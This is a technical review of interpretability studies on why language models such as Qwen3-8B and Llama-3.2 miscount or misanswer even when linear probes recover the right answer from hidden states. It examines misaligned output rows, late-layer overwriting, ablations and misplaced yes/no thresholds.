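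Not every row needs a large cosine with the count direction, though. Subtracting 5n from every score changes no ranking, and it makes the first entries of the nine rows −4, −3 and so on up to 4. The readout is still perfect, even though the row for 5 now has a first entry of 0 and is therefore at right angles to the count direction.

The readout's margin is also small. The right digit scores only 0.5 higher than its neighbours, and if all the rows were ten times shorter, the gap would be 0.05. Anything else in the hidden state that slightly raised one digit's score could then decide the answer.

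If the rows have no component along the count direction, the scores don't depend on n, and the model gives the same answer every time. Qwen3-8B did this on another of Garcia's tasks, finding the largest of several numbers in a passage. It always answered "1", although a probe accounted for 76% of the variation in the true maximum. The video models come close to this when choosing among the words "one" to "twenty". Khoshnoodi and Bargal found that how often each number appeared among the answers correlated at 0.41 with how common its word is in text. That correlation is modest, accounting for about a sixth of the variation, but it is consistent with a readout in which the constant part of the hidden state largely determines the answer.

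### What a small cosine leaves out

In *Say What You Know*, Wei, Kong and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of angle under better conditions. They used Qwen3.5-9B on eight yes-or-no tasks with images or videos, such as spotting hateful memes. Their probe and the output head both take the final hidden state at the position where the answer begins. The angles between the probe direction and the readout direction were between 86 and 89 degrees.

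In Wei and colleagues' results, a nearly orthogonal readout can still pick up most of the information about the answer, even though they offer near-orthogonality as the geometric reason why a model fails to say what it knows. The model's own answer margin ranked the cases well, with AUCs from 0.73 to 0.90. For questions about pathology images, the angle was 88.4 degrees, a cosine of 0.028, which is inside the range that Garcia treats as misaligned. The answer margin still had an AUC of 0.85 on that task, compared with 0.97 for the probe.

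This is possible because a probe's weights don't have to point along the direction in which the hidden states differ. Suppose a hidden state has the entries (v + e, e), where v is +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and e is noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best probe is (1, −1), because it cancels the noise and leaves v. A readout of (1, 1) is at right angles to that probe, but it gives v + 2e, which ranks a true claim above a false one 92% of the time if the noise follows a bell curve.

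The effect is large in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weights of each of 150 probes with the direction along which that probe's two groups of hidden states differed. The median cosine was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe's weights can therefore be nearly orthogonal to an output row whose logit changes when the answer changes.

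Garcia also tested other ways of finding the count direction. In the last five layers, the cosine was 0.011 for ridge regression, 0.038 for the difference between average states and 0.040 for the main axis of variation. The last two measures describe how the hidden state moves when the count changes, and their cosines are about three times the chance value, although Garcia regards all three as near chance. Both are still only about a third of the 0.115 measured for the next token, so the count seems poorly aligned, though less so than the headline figure suggests.

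Comparing a count direction with the raw rows is also an imperfect test. The nine digit rows have an average cosine of 0.735 with one another, so most of each row is a shared part that cannot tell one digit from another. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) removes the shared part first. It examines 32 directions that carry the causal effect of numbers in arithmetic, in a model with 5,120 dimensions, and finds that 8% to 11% of their content lies in the nine-dimensional space that separates the digits, compared with 0.2% for random directions. Arithmetic may have a better readout than counting, and a method that looks for causal effects on the answer will tend to find directions the output head uses. Removing the shared part would still leave the count direction poorly aligned with the digit rows, because with rows this similar it would only roughly double a cosine of 0.03.

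The cosine is even less informative for probes at early layers, because later layers can still convert the count into another form. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a system that tries to stop a model early and predict the next token from an intermediate layer. The system could accept at most 1.4% of the early predictions when it applied the output head directly, but 61% to 78% when a fitted matrix first converted the hidden states to the head's coordinates.

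A cosine also doesn't measure how far the hidden state moves. The digit rows in Qwen3-8B have an average length of 1.455. If a digit's row has a cosine of 0.03 with the count direction and the state moves a distance D along that direction, the digit's score changes by 1.455 × 0.03 × D. That is only 0.04 for a distance of 1, which hardly matters, but 0.87 for a distance of 20, which is enough to change which digit wins when the scores are close. A more useful measurement would take the average change in the final state when the count goes from n to n + 1, and compute its dot product with the difference between the rows for those two digits. This gives the amount by which one more cat changes the gap between the two digits' scores.

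### How training shapes a token's row

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. The loss at each position is −log p(y), where y is the token that actually comes next. For the output row of a token t, the gradient of this loss is

(p_t − 1[y = t]) · h

where 1[y = t] is 1 if t comes next and 0 otherwise. Training moves the row a small step against the gradient. When t does come next, its row moves towards the current hidden state, by an amount proportional to 1 − p_t. When another token comes next, the row moves away from the state, by an amount proportional to p_t.

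*Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) calls these two contributions "label hits" and "softmax background". For a rare token, p_t is usually small, so the label hits often dominate. The row then comes to resemble the states that typically precede the token.

Digits aren't rare, but they mostly appear in dates, numbered lists and the like, and seldom follow a passage about cats and a request to count them. Garcia argues that the average state before a digit therefore has almost no component along the count direction, so training doesn't align the digit rows with it. This much is plausible. Garcia also claims that once the rows are at right angles to the count direction, the gradient along that direction is close to zero, which makes the misalignment a stable fixed point of training.

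The second claim doesn't follow from the formula. Let c be a vector of length 1 along the count direction. The gradient for the row's component along c is the average, over all training positions, of

(p_t − 1[y = t]) · (h · c)

The row's current alignment with c affects this gradient only through the probability p_t. The other factor, h · c, is the amount of count information in the hidden state, and it can be large even when the row is orthogonal to c. The gradient is nonzero as long as the model makes errors in counting contexts and those errors vary with the count.

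A small case makes this concrete. Suppose the counts 1 to 9 are equally common, h · c equals the count n, and the model, ignoring the count, gives each digit a probability of 1/9. For the row of digit k, the average of p_k · n is 5/9, and the average of 1[n = k] · n is k/9. Training therefore pushes the row along c in proportion to

(k − 5) / 9

The row for 9 moves up, the row for 1 moves down and the row for 5 does not move. The working readout needed this pattern, and the push occurs exactly where the rows are at right angles to the count.

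If only one training position in a million is a counting question, the average push on the output rows to read the answer is a million times weaker than if every position were one. Rarity should therefore slow learning, and training may end before the rows have caught up. For the rows to stop changing while the model still fails at counting, something would have to oppose that push. A penalty on large weights could do so by pulling the rows back as fast as the few counting examples push them. Other texts could too, if the same direction has a different meaning in them. For fixed hidden states, the loss is a convex function of the output rows, so where the gradient is zero, no other rows would do better on the training text as a whole. If the rows settled there and the model still failed at counting, they would be a compromise with more common text.

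*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) describes another way training can converge to the wrong solution. In a simple model, Adam, the usual kind of training algorithm for language models, has fixed points that are biased for rare tokens, unlike plain gradient descent. This bias affects a rare token's overall probability, so it doesn't explain why the probability of a common token such as "3" would not change with a count.

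### Do the rows catch up?

Garcia retrained the nine digit rows on two kinds of text, starting from nearly the same point. After 3,000 steps on sums such as "3+4=7", their cosine with the count direction rose by only 0.0009, and counting accuracy fell from 24.5% to 18.0%. After training on counting examples, the cosine rose from 0.0074 to 0.0280 and accuracy reached 51.5%.

The contrast supports the first half of Garcia's account. More practice at writing digits doesn't help, because the rows need examples in which the hidden state contains the count and the count determines the next token. The contrast also shows that right angles don't stop the rows from learning, since the counting examples immediately moved the rows out of that position. Garcia can reply that the misalignment was stable only for the original mix of text, but that is a much weaker claim, and slow learning explains the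 result equally well.

The retraining result also counts against the cosine as a measure of the problem. Accuracy more than doubled, but the cosine was still only 0.0280 afterward, below the 0.032 that Garcia's summary calls nearly orthogonal and that is supposed to explain the failure.

Evidence from partly trained models also favours slow learning. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested whether Pythia-6.9B continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". By step 512, less than half a percent of the way through training, a probe on the final hidden state could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's output was at chance. The output later caught up on several tasks.

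At that early stage, no output head saved from the middle of training could read the subject's number from the state either, so both the hidden states and the rows had to change. For predicting ordinary text, however, the rows lagged behind the hidden states. When He and colleagues applied the output head from step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256, the loss fell by 1.50 nats, making the correct token about 4.5 times as probable (on a geometric average).

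They also trained small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the output head learned. The slower the head, the larger the early gap between a probe and the model's output on a simple task, predicting how common the next word is. The gap closed by step 1,024 at normal speed and at four times normal speed, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of normal speed. If the gap were a stable fixed point, it would not have closed. However, each setting had only one run, and the tasks occur constantly in ordinary text. In a context as rare as explicit counting, the gap could take longer than the whole of training to close.

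### Longer rows and louder tokens

A token's score is the length of its row times the length of the hidden state times the cosine of the angle between them. If two rows are at the same angle to the state and the cosine is positive, the token with the longer row scores higher. In Qwen3-8B, the digit rows have an average length of 1.455, compared with 1.638 for the whole vocabulary. The row for the space has a length of 1.845, so at the same angle the space would score 27% higher than an average digit.

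Row length depends on how often a token occurs. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) shows that, early in OLMo-1B's training, rows get longer with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then get shorter for very frequent tokens. Digits may have short rows because they are so common.

Garcia multiplied the digit rows by 2 or 3, which made them longer without changing their directions. The share of prompts on which the right digit was the top token in the whole vocabulary rose from 0% to 26.5%. Lengthening all nine rows by the same factor can make the model write a digit where it otherwise would not, but it cannot change which digit ranks highest, because that depends on the rows' directions. The share therefore could not exceed 26.8%, the accuracy under restricted choice in this test.

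Garcia's test of random hidden states is weaker evidence than it looks. A digit was the top token in 0.0% of 10,000 random states, but the vocabulary has 151,936 tokens. If every token were equally likely to be the top token, one of the nine digits would be on top less than once in 10,000 draws on average.

The unmodified model's 0% may not be a counting failure either, because a reply that begins with a space or a few introductory words can still give the right number. In one set of tests, the model's first token was never a digit, but 99.7% of its replies contained a digit within eight tokens.

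### Repairs under each scoring rule

How well Garcia's repairs work depends heavily on how the evaluator reads the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-8B on counting animals. A dash means the study reports no matched score.

| Change to the model | Restricted choice (nine digits) | Top token in the whole vocabulary | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
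| Nine digit rows retrained | 60.7 | – | 0.0 |
| Nine digit rows retrained to beat all other tokens | – | 60.3 | – |
| Adapter on attention weights | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.1 |
| Probe's rounded answer used instead | 98.7 | – | 96.0 |

Retraining nine rows of the output head changes only 36,864 weights and does not alter the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The rise in accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% is therefore direct evidence that the original rows read the state badly. The same retraining raised accuracy from 49.3% to 98.0% for counting letters and from 57.7% to 99.2% for finding the length of a list.

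In free generation, the same rows made the model worse. On a separate set of 2,000 prompts, the unmodified model wrote the right number 25.5% of the time. After the repair, no reply contained a digit in its first eight tokens. This is probably because a choice restricted to the nine digits depends only on the differences between their scores, so such a repair can lower all nine scores together. When Garcia blocked every token except the digits, the repaired model got 59.2% right.

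The second version of the repair also trains the digit rows to outscore the best competing token, and it makes the right digit the top token 60.3% of the time. Under greedy decoding, its replies should therefore begin with the right digit about that often. The 0% result came from the first version, so it doesn't show that changing output rows can never repair free generation.

Both versions stop at around 60%, which Garcia attributes to competition from spaces, punctuation and other tokens. Those tokens can't explain the restricted-choice result, where the model chooses only among the nine digits. If they were the cause, accuracy should also be lowest for 9, the digit that faces the most competition. In the unmodified model, the right digit ranks 9th in the vocabulary when the answer is 1, 70th when it is 7 and 93rd when it is 9. But after the repair, accuracy is 92.3% for a count of 1, 30.6%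 for 7 and 71.9% for 9.

The quadratic readout suggests a simpler reason. A digit in the middle of the range has to score higher than a neighbour on each side, by a narrow margin, whereas 1 and 9 have only one neighbour. Small errors in fitting the rows would therefore cause the most mistakes on the middle digits. Garcia also found that the final states for the same count vary widely with the animals and the wording, which makes the rows hard to fit from several hundred examples. For lists, where the states vary less, the repair brought accuracy close to 100%. On prompts in chat format, nine retrained rows chose the right first digit 99.9% of the time, so the ceiling is not inherent to the output head.

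The adapter is a set of small trainable matrices, with 7.67 million parameters, that Garcia added to the attention weights in all 36 layers. It changes the hidden states that reach the output head but leaves the head itself unchanged. In free generation, it averaged 83.1% over five runs trained on a mixture of tasks and scored between 94.5% and 97.0% in three runs trained only on counting animals. The original digit rows can therefore report a count if the earlier layers put it in the right form. The problem is a mismatch between the hidden states and the digit rows, and changing either can fix it. But training an adapter of this size can also make the model answer immediately with a digit, or count better, so the adapter's success doesn't isolate the mismatch as well as the nine-row repair does.

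In the last row of the table, a program takes the answer from the probe. Any other source of correct answers would have worked equally well, so that row provides no evidence about the output head.

### Cases the geometry does not explain

Qwen3-8B counts well on more natural prompts. It got 88.7% right on 540 that Garcia wrote in the style of stories, news reports, recipes and so on, with eight kinds of things to count. Yet the cosine between the count direction and the digit rows was 0.015, as close to chance as on the prompts where the model mostly fails.

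Garcia takes this as a sign that the bottleneck is general, because the probe still did 7.6 points better than the model. The comparison between the two kinds of prompt is more important. The digit rows are the same and the cosine is almost the same, but accuracy is very different, so the cosine cannot be what separates success from failure. However, the model could write up to 15 tokens on the natural prompts, and its hidden state might be better aligned when it answers. If so, the cosine was measured at the wrong position, and the same doubt applies to free generation on the original prompts.

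The adapters raise a similar problem. Garcia put adapters on different parts of the network and measured each one's accuracy in free generation and the median rank of the correct digit at the end of the prompt. An adapter on the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, reached 96.0% accuracy while the correct digit stayed at rank 3,384. An adapter on the attention keys brought the digit to rank 1 but reached only 49.5% accuracy.

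The output head produces every token of the reply, and under greedy decoding the model writes a digit only when that digit ranks first. The digit must therefore have reached rank 1 at a later position in nearly all the correct replies. So Garcia can't be right that the feed-forward adapter improves the model's general capacity without making the count more readable to the output head. The rank at the end of the prompt measures whether the model is about to write the digit, not whether it can report the count.

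As a control, Garcia applied the same methods to MMLU, where the model chooses among the letters A to D. Qwen3-8B answered 70.2% of the questions correctly, and the cosines between the probe and the four letters' output-head rows were between 0.31 and 0.48. Retraining the rows lowered accuracy to 55.6%. The high cosines show that strong alignment is possible on a task the model handles well, but not that it is necessary, since Wei and colleagues found useful answers at cosines below 0.07. The fall in accuracy is also weak evidence that the original rows were sound, because retraining thousands of weights on a few thousand varied questions can easily make them worse. Retraining also lowered the share of prompts with the right digit as the top token in Garcia's addition task, from 88.7% to 56.0%.

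Other counting errors follow a pattern that an unread direction would not produce. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters how many words a list contained. When a model was wrong, a probe on the last layer still gave the right count 85% to 96% of the time. They warn that this result doesn't show whether the output head uses the same direction as the probe.

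With common English words, Qwen 2.5-32B gave the right count for every list of 10 but for only 5% of the lists of 11, for which it tended to answer 12. For lists of 15 it tended to answer 14. The answers would not follow the length of the list so closely if the model's output rows could not read the count. Most of the information evidently reaches the output, but the model then favors a nearby even number. When Ait Hou and colleagues had it number the items before answering, it was right at least 98% of the time. Errors of this kind are more likely to come from a late layer that overwrites a correct count, as *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) proposes for lists of repeated words, than from a direction the output head cannot read.

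## When a late layer overwrites the answer

Small models miscount repeated words in a regular way. In Venkatesh's *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, the prompt repeats the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asks for the count as an integer. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14, while Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B correctly answer 10. Venkatesh argues that the failing models hold the right count until a feed-forward block near the end of the network replaces it with a fixed wrong number. This account places the error before the output head, whereas Garcia argues that the head's rows for digits aren't aligned with the direction that encodes the count.

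Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the ten identical runs of each prompt count as one observation. The wrong answer also stays the same only within a range of list lengths. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 for every length tested from 8 to 15 words, which is correct for eight words, and the models' answers grow beyond about 30 words.

### From 12 to 8

Venkatesh applied the logit lens at each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B and noted which number from 1 to 19 scored highest. A number first outscores every other token in the vocabulary at layer 13, and that number is 12. It still leads after the attention part of layer 14, but that layer's feed-forward block puts 8 in first place, where it stays. The correct answer, 10, is among the top five tokens from layer 14 onward but never ranks first.

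The 12 that the block replaces is already wrong. The number entering layer 14 is 12 for every list length tested from 7 to 15, so it doesn't depend on the count. The lens shows the block replacing one fixed number with another, with no sign of a correct count being lost.

Llama-3.2-3B fits the account better. Its lens shows 14 after layer 22 and 10 after layer 24, and then the feed-forward block of layer 26 restores 14. The number entering layer 26 also rises at first as the list gets longer, from 6 for seven words to 8 for nine and 10 for ten, but it is still 10 for eleven and twelve.

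The decisive blocks lie at 87.5% of the network's depth in Llama-3.2-1B, 92.8% in Llama-3.2-3B and 85.7% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Venkatesh treats this range of 85–93% as a regularity across model families, but it is a weak one, because the lens shows no numbers in these three models before 75% to 81% of the depth. The final number could therefore only have been settled in the last quarter. Correct answers form late too. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan copied the hidden state at the end of one prompt into another and checked at which layer the answer carried over. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, this first worked reliably at layer 68 for counting and for copying a number out of the prompt, and at layer 65 for looking one up in a list. A number that appears at 85% of the depth is therefore not unusual, and what the lens showed earlier need not have been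 a draft of the answer.

### Removing the block

To test whether the block causes the error, Venkatesh ablated it, which means replacing its output and letting the rest of the network run. One version replaces the output with zeros. The other, used on the 3B model, replaces it with the block's average output on lists of different words. The table gives the models' answers.

| Words in the list | 1B, intact | 1B, zeros at layer 14 | 3B, zeros at layer 26 | 3B, average at layer 26 |
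|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, the ablation changes nothing for lists of nine to eleven words, including the list of ten on which the whole account rests. Other parts of the network evidently produce the 8 without this block. Where the ablation does change the answer, the new answer is always wrong, and for eight words it replaces a correct one. For twelve words, the lens showed the correct number just before the block, but the ablated model answers 16. Venkatesh concedes that removing the block only redirects the failure. The paper still calls the block causally responsible for the failure, even though removing it left the wrong answer unchanged for the list of ten.

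The last column is much better evidence. When the block's output at layer 26 is replaced with its average, the 3B model is exactly right for three of the six lengths and off by one for the others. The average is the same for every list, so it can't make the answers rise with the length. The model must have been carrying a roughly correct signal that the block's normal output was overriding. Replacing the output with zeros works less well, although it also moves the scores towards the right answer at every length. Zeroing a block can give the later layers a hidden state unlike any that occurred in training, so a failure to recover the answer this way is only weak evidence against overwriting.

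### Commas, digits and other wordings

Llama-3.2-3B correctly answers 10 when the words are separated by commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces. With spaces, the block at layer 26 adds 1.75 to the score of 14 relative to that of 10, but with commas it subtracts 4.13, which favours the right answer. Llama-3.2-1B still answers 8 with commas, and it starts to miscount ten different words, which it counted correctly with spaces. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen2.5-1.5B. Commas fix the count in its main table, but according to a later passage, no separator does.

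The wording of the question matters as much. Llama-3.2-3B gets the ten-word list right when asked "How many times does the word 'apple' appear", even though the block at layer 26 still pushes towards the wrong number, by 1.06. It also answers 10 when asked to "tally" the occurrences, but the lens then shows 8 both before and after layer 26. If the lens is accurate, the last two layers corrected a wrong answer, so a late change in the leading number can fix an answer as well as spoil it. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) proposes that late layers often correct wrong answers, and tests this by weakening them to see whether the model makes more errors, though at least one of its comparisons was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

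Asked to count ten copies of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X", Llama-3.2-1B answers 8, but it answers 10 for ten copies of "1" or "0" and 9 for ten copies of "7". Venkatesh infers that the model can count digits and that its wrong answer is a default tied to lists of words. But this test used only lists of ten, so a model that answers 10 by default for repeated ones and zeros would give the same results. Testing a few lists of nine or twelve digits would distinguish between these explanations.

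### Does the probe read the count or the length?

The claim that the right count is inside these models rests on linear probes. Venkatesh trained them on 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repeated words, and separately on 11 prompts with 3 to 13 different words, with one prompt per length, and tested each probe on the length left out of its training. For repeated words in Llama-3.2-1B, R² is above 0.99 from the first layer on and 0.997 at layer 14.

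In Llama-3.2-3B, R² is 0.95 at layer 26. For counts from 3 to 15 with normally distributed errors, rounding the estimate would give the right number only about 45% of the time. The paper's phrase "near-perfect" is therefore too strong for this model, the only one in which the ablation supports overwriting. An approximate count still fits the answers in the table's last column, which are all within one of the correct count.

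A more serious problem is that the number of apples in these prompts always equals the length of the list. Venkatesh checked that each word is a single token, which rules out one explanation of the miscounting but also means that each extra apple moves the end of the prompt by exactly one position. A probe that reads only the position of the last token would score just as well. The high R² after a single layer is consistent with a signal as simple as position. The paper has no control for this. Count and length also match in the lists of different words, and although one prompt has a banana among nine apples, Venkatesh did not train the probes on lists in which count and length vary separately.

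For a list of identical words, the prompt's length is enough to work out the answer, by subtracting the number of tokens in the rest of the prompt. But a model can represent the length of its prompt without counting the words, so there may be no count for a late layer to overwrite.

Dai and Fan ran the missing control on six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, using mixed lists, in which the target appears a given number of times among other items. Count and length were both readable, along directions mostly close to perpendicular, so these models represent count separately from length. However, a probe trained on plain lists did not work on the mixed ones, as one would expect if it had learned length or something else specific to plain lists. Probes trained on the mixed lists found the exact count in only 19% to 29% of trials, and beat the model's own answers in only three of the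 six models. Garcia's probes don't have this weakness, because Garcia varied the count, the passage length and the distractors independently.

The ablation result for Llama-3.2-3B doesn't depend on any probe. Whether the signal represents count or length, the later layers can turn it into a nearly correct answer once the block is ablated. No such result exists for Llama-3.2-1B, so probes are the only evidence for the claim that this model knows the answer.

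### Letters in words, and values in long prompts

Other researchers have reported late suppression on tasks where the answer is not a length. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models of 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word, with true counts of 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, and Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers evenly. At the last token of the word, probes found the right count more than 80% of the time at most layers, on words they had not been trained on. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%, so some of the information was lost between the two tokens, before any late layer could suppress it.

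Datta and colleagues measured suppression by taking prompts that the model got wrong and tracking, across layers, the probability of its eventual answer minus that of the correct one. The final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. But the gap would grow even if the correct answer had never been ahead, because the lens gives every number a tiny probability in early layers, and the researchers selected prompts where the wrong answer leads at the end. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layers seem to push towards "1" in general, which helps whenever the letter occurs once.

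In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied what they call procedural hallucinations, in which a model fails to report a value plainly stated in its prompt. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", continues with 256 tokens of filler, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and asks for KEY1. The filler also repeats the competing word a dozen times. Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20% of the time. In 64% of its errors it named a wrong word from the set of about 50 candidates, and in the rest it wrote something else. On the wrong-word errors, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

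That is the best of four settings. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy was 39.0%. In the other two settings, which used the harder task of recalling the first of several values given to the same key, it was 35.4% and 12.4%. The prompts also always ask the same question. If the final state holds both words, each marked by its place in the prompt, a probe can learn to always report the one given to KEY1. The probe would then be making the selection that the model failed to make. Asking for KEY2 half the time would test this.

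The probe succeeded at the final layer, whose state the output head reads, so no late layer had erased the value. Karim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that late feed-forward blocks corrupt the answer. Their evidence comes from activation patching, which copies one component's output from a successful run into a failed one. Copying late attention outputs often improved the correct word's lead over its competitor, in one case recovering 36% of the difference between the two runs. Copying some late feed-forward outputs reduced that lead by up to 20%.

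But the second result suggests the opposite. If a block's output from a successful run makes the failing run worse, the block was doing less harm in the failing run than in the successful one. It may well make the correct word less likely in both runs, but it can't explain why only one fails. The attention layers, which bring the value forward from earlier in the prompt, are a more likely cause.

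### Telling the two failures apart

"Overwriting" is a slightly misleading word, because a block doesn't replace the hidden state but adds a vector u to it. Leaving aside the final rescaling, a block changes the lead of 10 over 8 by

(w_10 − w_8) · u

and it can do so without touching the directions at right angles to w_10 − w_8. A probe that reads one of those directions is as accurate after the block as before. High probe accuracy combined with a wrong answer is therefore what both accounts predict, and it can't decide between them.

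Removing the last block can show whether it overwrites the correct answer or the output rows don't use the count at all. Suppose a list has 10 items and the model answers 8. If the score for 10 is 1 point above the score for 8 before the last block, and the block lowers that difference by 3, the model would answer 10 without the block. If the output rows don't use the count, the score for 10 might be 0.5 below the score for 8 for every list, and removing the block would leave it below. The test has to cover many counts, since a model that falls back on a fixed answer will be right for one of them.

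| Test | Unread answer | Overwritten answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leading number before the late blocks | does not follow the count | follows the count |
| Late block removed | answers still wrong | answers right for most counts |
| Output rows retrained on the final state | answers improve | answers improve, unless the count was erased |
| Probe on the final state | accurate | accurate, unless the count was erased |

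The lens alone is not enough to show that a late layer overwrites an answer. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a pattern across layers suggested that late feed-forward blocks were suppressing one of two answers. When the researchers patched the blocks one at a time, no block had an effect large enough to explain the pattern, and the most active ones mainly promoted the right answer.

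By these tests, Llama-3.2-1B shows no sign of overwriting a correct answer, while Llama-3.2-3B probably does overwrite one on the original prompt. In Qwen3-8B, the correct answer seems to go unread rather than being overwritten. At the last token of Garcia's prompts, the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct number first among the numbers 1 to 20 peaks at 41.6% at layer 26 and ends at 38.6%. This net drop of three points is far too small to explain the errors, and retraining the digit rows corrects many of them.

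Both failures can also combine in a single answer. When the output rows read the count only weakly, the right number has a small lead, and a modest push from a late block is enough to reverse it. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the block at layer 26 pushes towards the wrong number under both wordings of the question. The answer is wrong when the push is 1.75 and right when it is 1.06.

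## When the answer reaches the scores but the threshold is misplaced

On a yes-or-no question, the answer margin (the score of YES minus that of NO) can be higher for true claims than for false ones but above zero for both, so the model says YES to both. This happens in the first version of the toy model with two numbers. Villuri and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, and they argue that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores.

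### A model that always answers YES

Each prompt contains the premises of a proof, a candidate conclusion and a question about whether the conclusion follows. Thirty proof forms in twenty subject areas make 600 problems. Villuri and colleagues used each problem twice, once with the true conclusion and once with a foil, which is a false conclusion made by changing the true one's meaning in a single way. In 527 foils the change turns a statement into its opposite. Another 46 refer to the wrong thing from the premises, and 27 swap parts between two clauses. For example, the foil for "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested" swaps "application" and "module". A language model wrote these foils and could have left traces of its style in them, so the researchers also generated 503 foils with fixed rules.

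Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,703 prompts, even when the question named NO first. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states distinguished true conclusions from foils with an AUC of 0.964 on proof forms it had not been trained on. Testing on new forms matters because a probe trained on nineteen versions of a form could learn, for example, that the true conclusion contains "not", and classify the twentieth by checking for that word.

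The answer margin, which needs no training, had an AUC of 0.887 on the 1,200 balanced prompts. Every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The margins were centered at about 2.9, so on a typical prompt YES got about 95% of the two answers' combined probability.

Much of the probe's signal is how plausible the conclusion sounds by itself. When Villuri and colleagues retrained the probe on prompts without premises, its AUC was still 0.817, compared with 0.828 with premises from a different problem and 0.962 with the right ones. For negated conclusions, which make up most of the foils, the AUC without premises was 0.933. The hidden states do reflect some real checking against the premises, because on foils that exchange who does what to whom, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. But they ran this control only on the probe, so the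 margin's 0.887 could come largely from plausibility.

### Moving the threshold

If only the threshold is wrong, changing that one number should correct the answers. Villuri and colleagues again held out one proof form at a time. They fitted a cutoff τ on the other forms, then answered YES on the held-out form only when the margin exceeded τ. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, and τ was about 2.93 every time.

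That is as much as a threshold can do here. Suppose the margins for true and false conclusions follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d′ standard deviations apart. The best cutoff is halfway between the centres, and its accuracy is

Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Villuri and colleagues measured a d′ of 1.72, which gives Φ(0.86), or 80.5%. The remaining errors come from the overlap between the curves, and only a better ranking could remove them. The probe's ranking is better, and its accuracy is 89.8%.

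Correcting the cutoff doesn't need labelled examples. Setting it at the median margin also gives 81.0%, and this requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are true.

The idea is older than the literature on hidden knowledge. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a few labelled film reviews and asked it to classify another. With one such prompt, it classified far too many reviews as positive, but raising the cutoff for "Positive" from a probability of 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate. They traced the bias to GPT-3's tendency to give higher probabilities to labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in general. To estimate the bias without labelled data, they replaced the review with "N/A". In one case, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for this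 input, so they rescaled its probabilities to make both labels equally likely for "N/A".

When Villuri and colleagues tried this on the logic task, accuracy reached only 55.9%, and the estimated offset moved by two standard deviations depending on which placeholder they used. *Batch Calibration* (2023) suggests a reason. When a task compares two texts and both are replaced with "N/A", the model may treat the second as following from the first, so the prompt is not neutral.

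Putting worked examples in the prompt does much better. With four examples, Qwen3-0.6B's average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margin's AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893 on the same 1,120 prompts, so the examples evidently showed the model where to put the threshold and taught it little logic. They also reordered some prompts (the rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79), but the resulting gains and losses in AUC nearly cancelled out.

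Even a sentence about how common each answer is can move the threshold. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were by a person or an AI, and stated in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "AI" should differ between the two prompts by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

for every text. In six base models, meaning models without training as assistants, the difference was between 0.18 and 1.40. In five of the six assistant versions it was between 3.67 and 10.93. The assistants overreacted to the sentence, although part of the increase arises because their margins are more spread out in general.

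### Different prompts and larger models

Villuri and colleagues then tested five models from three families with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and both orders of the options, for 120 combinations in all. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Every model was at chance once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations.

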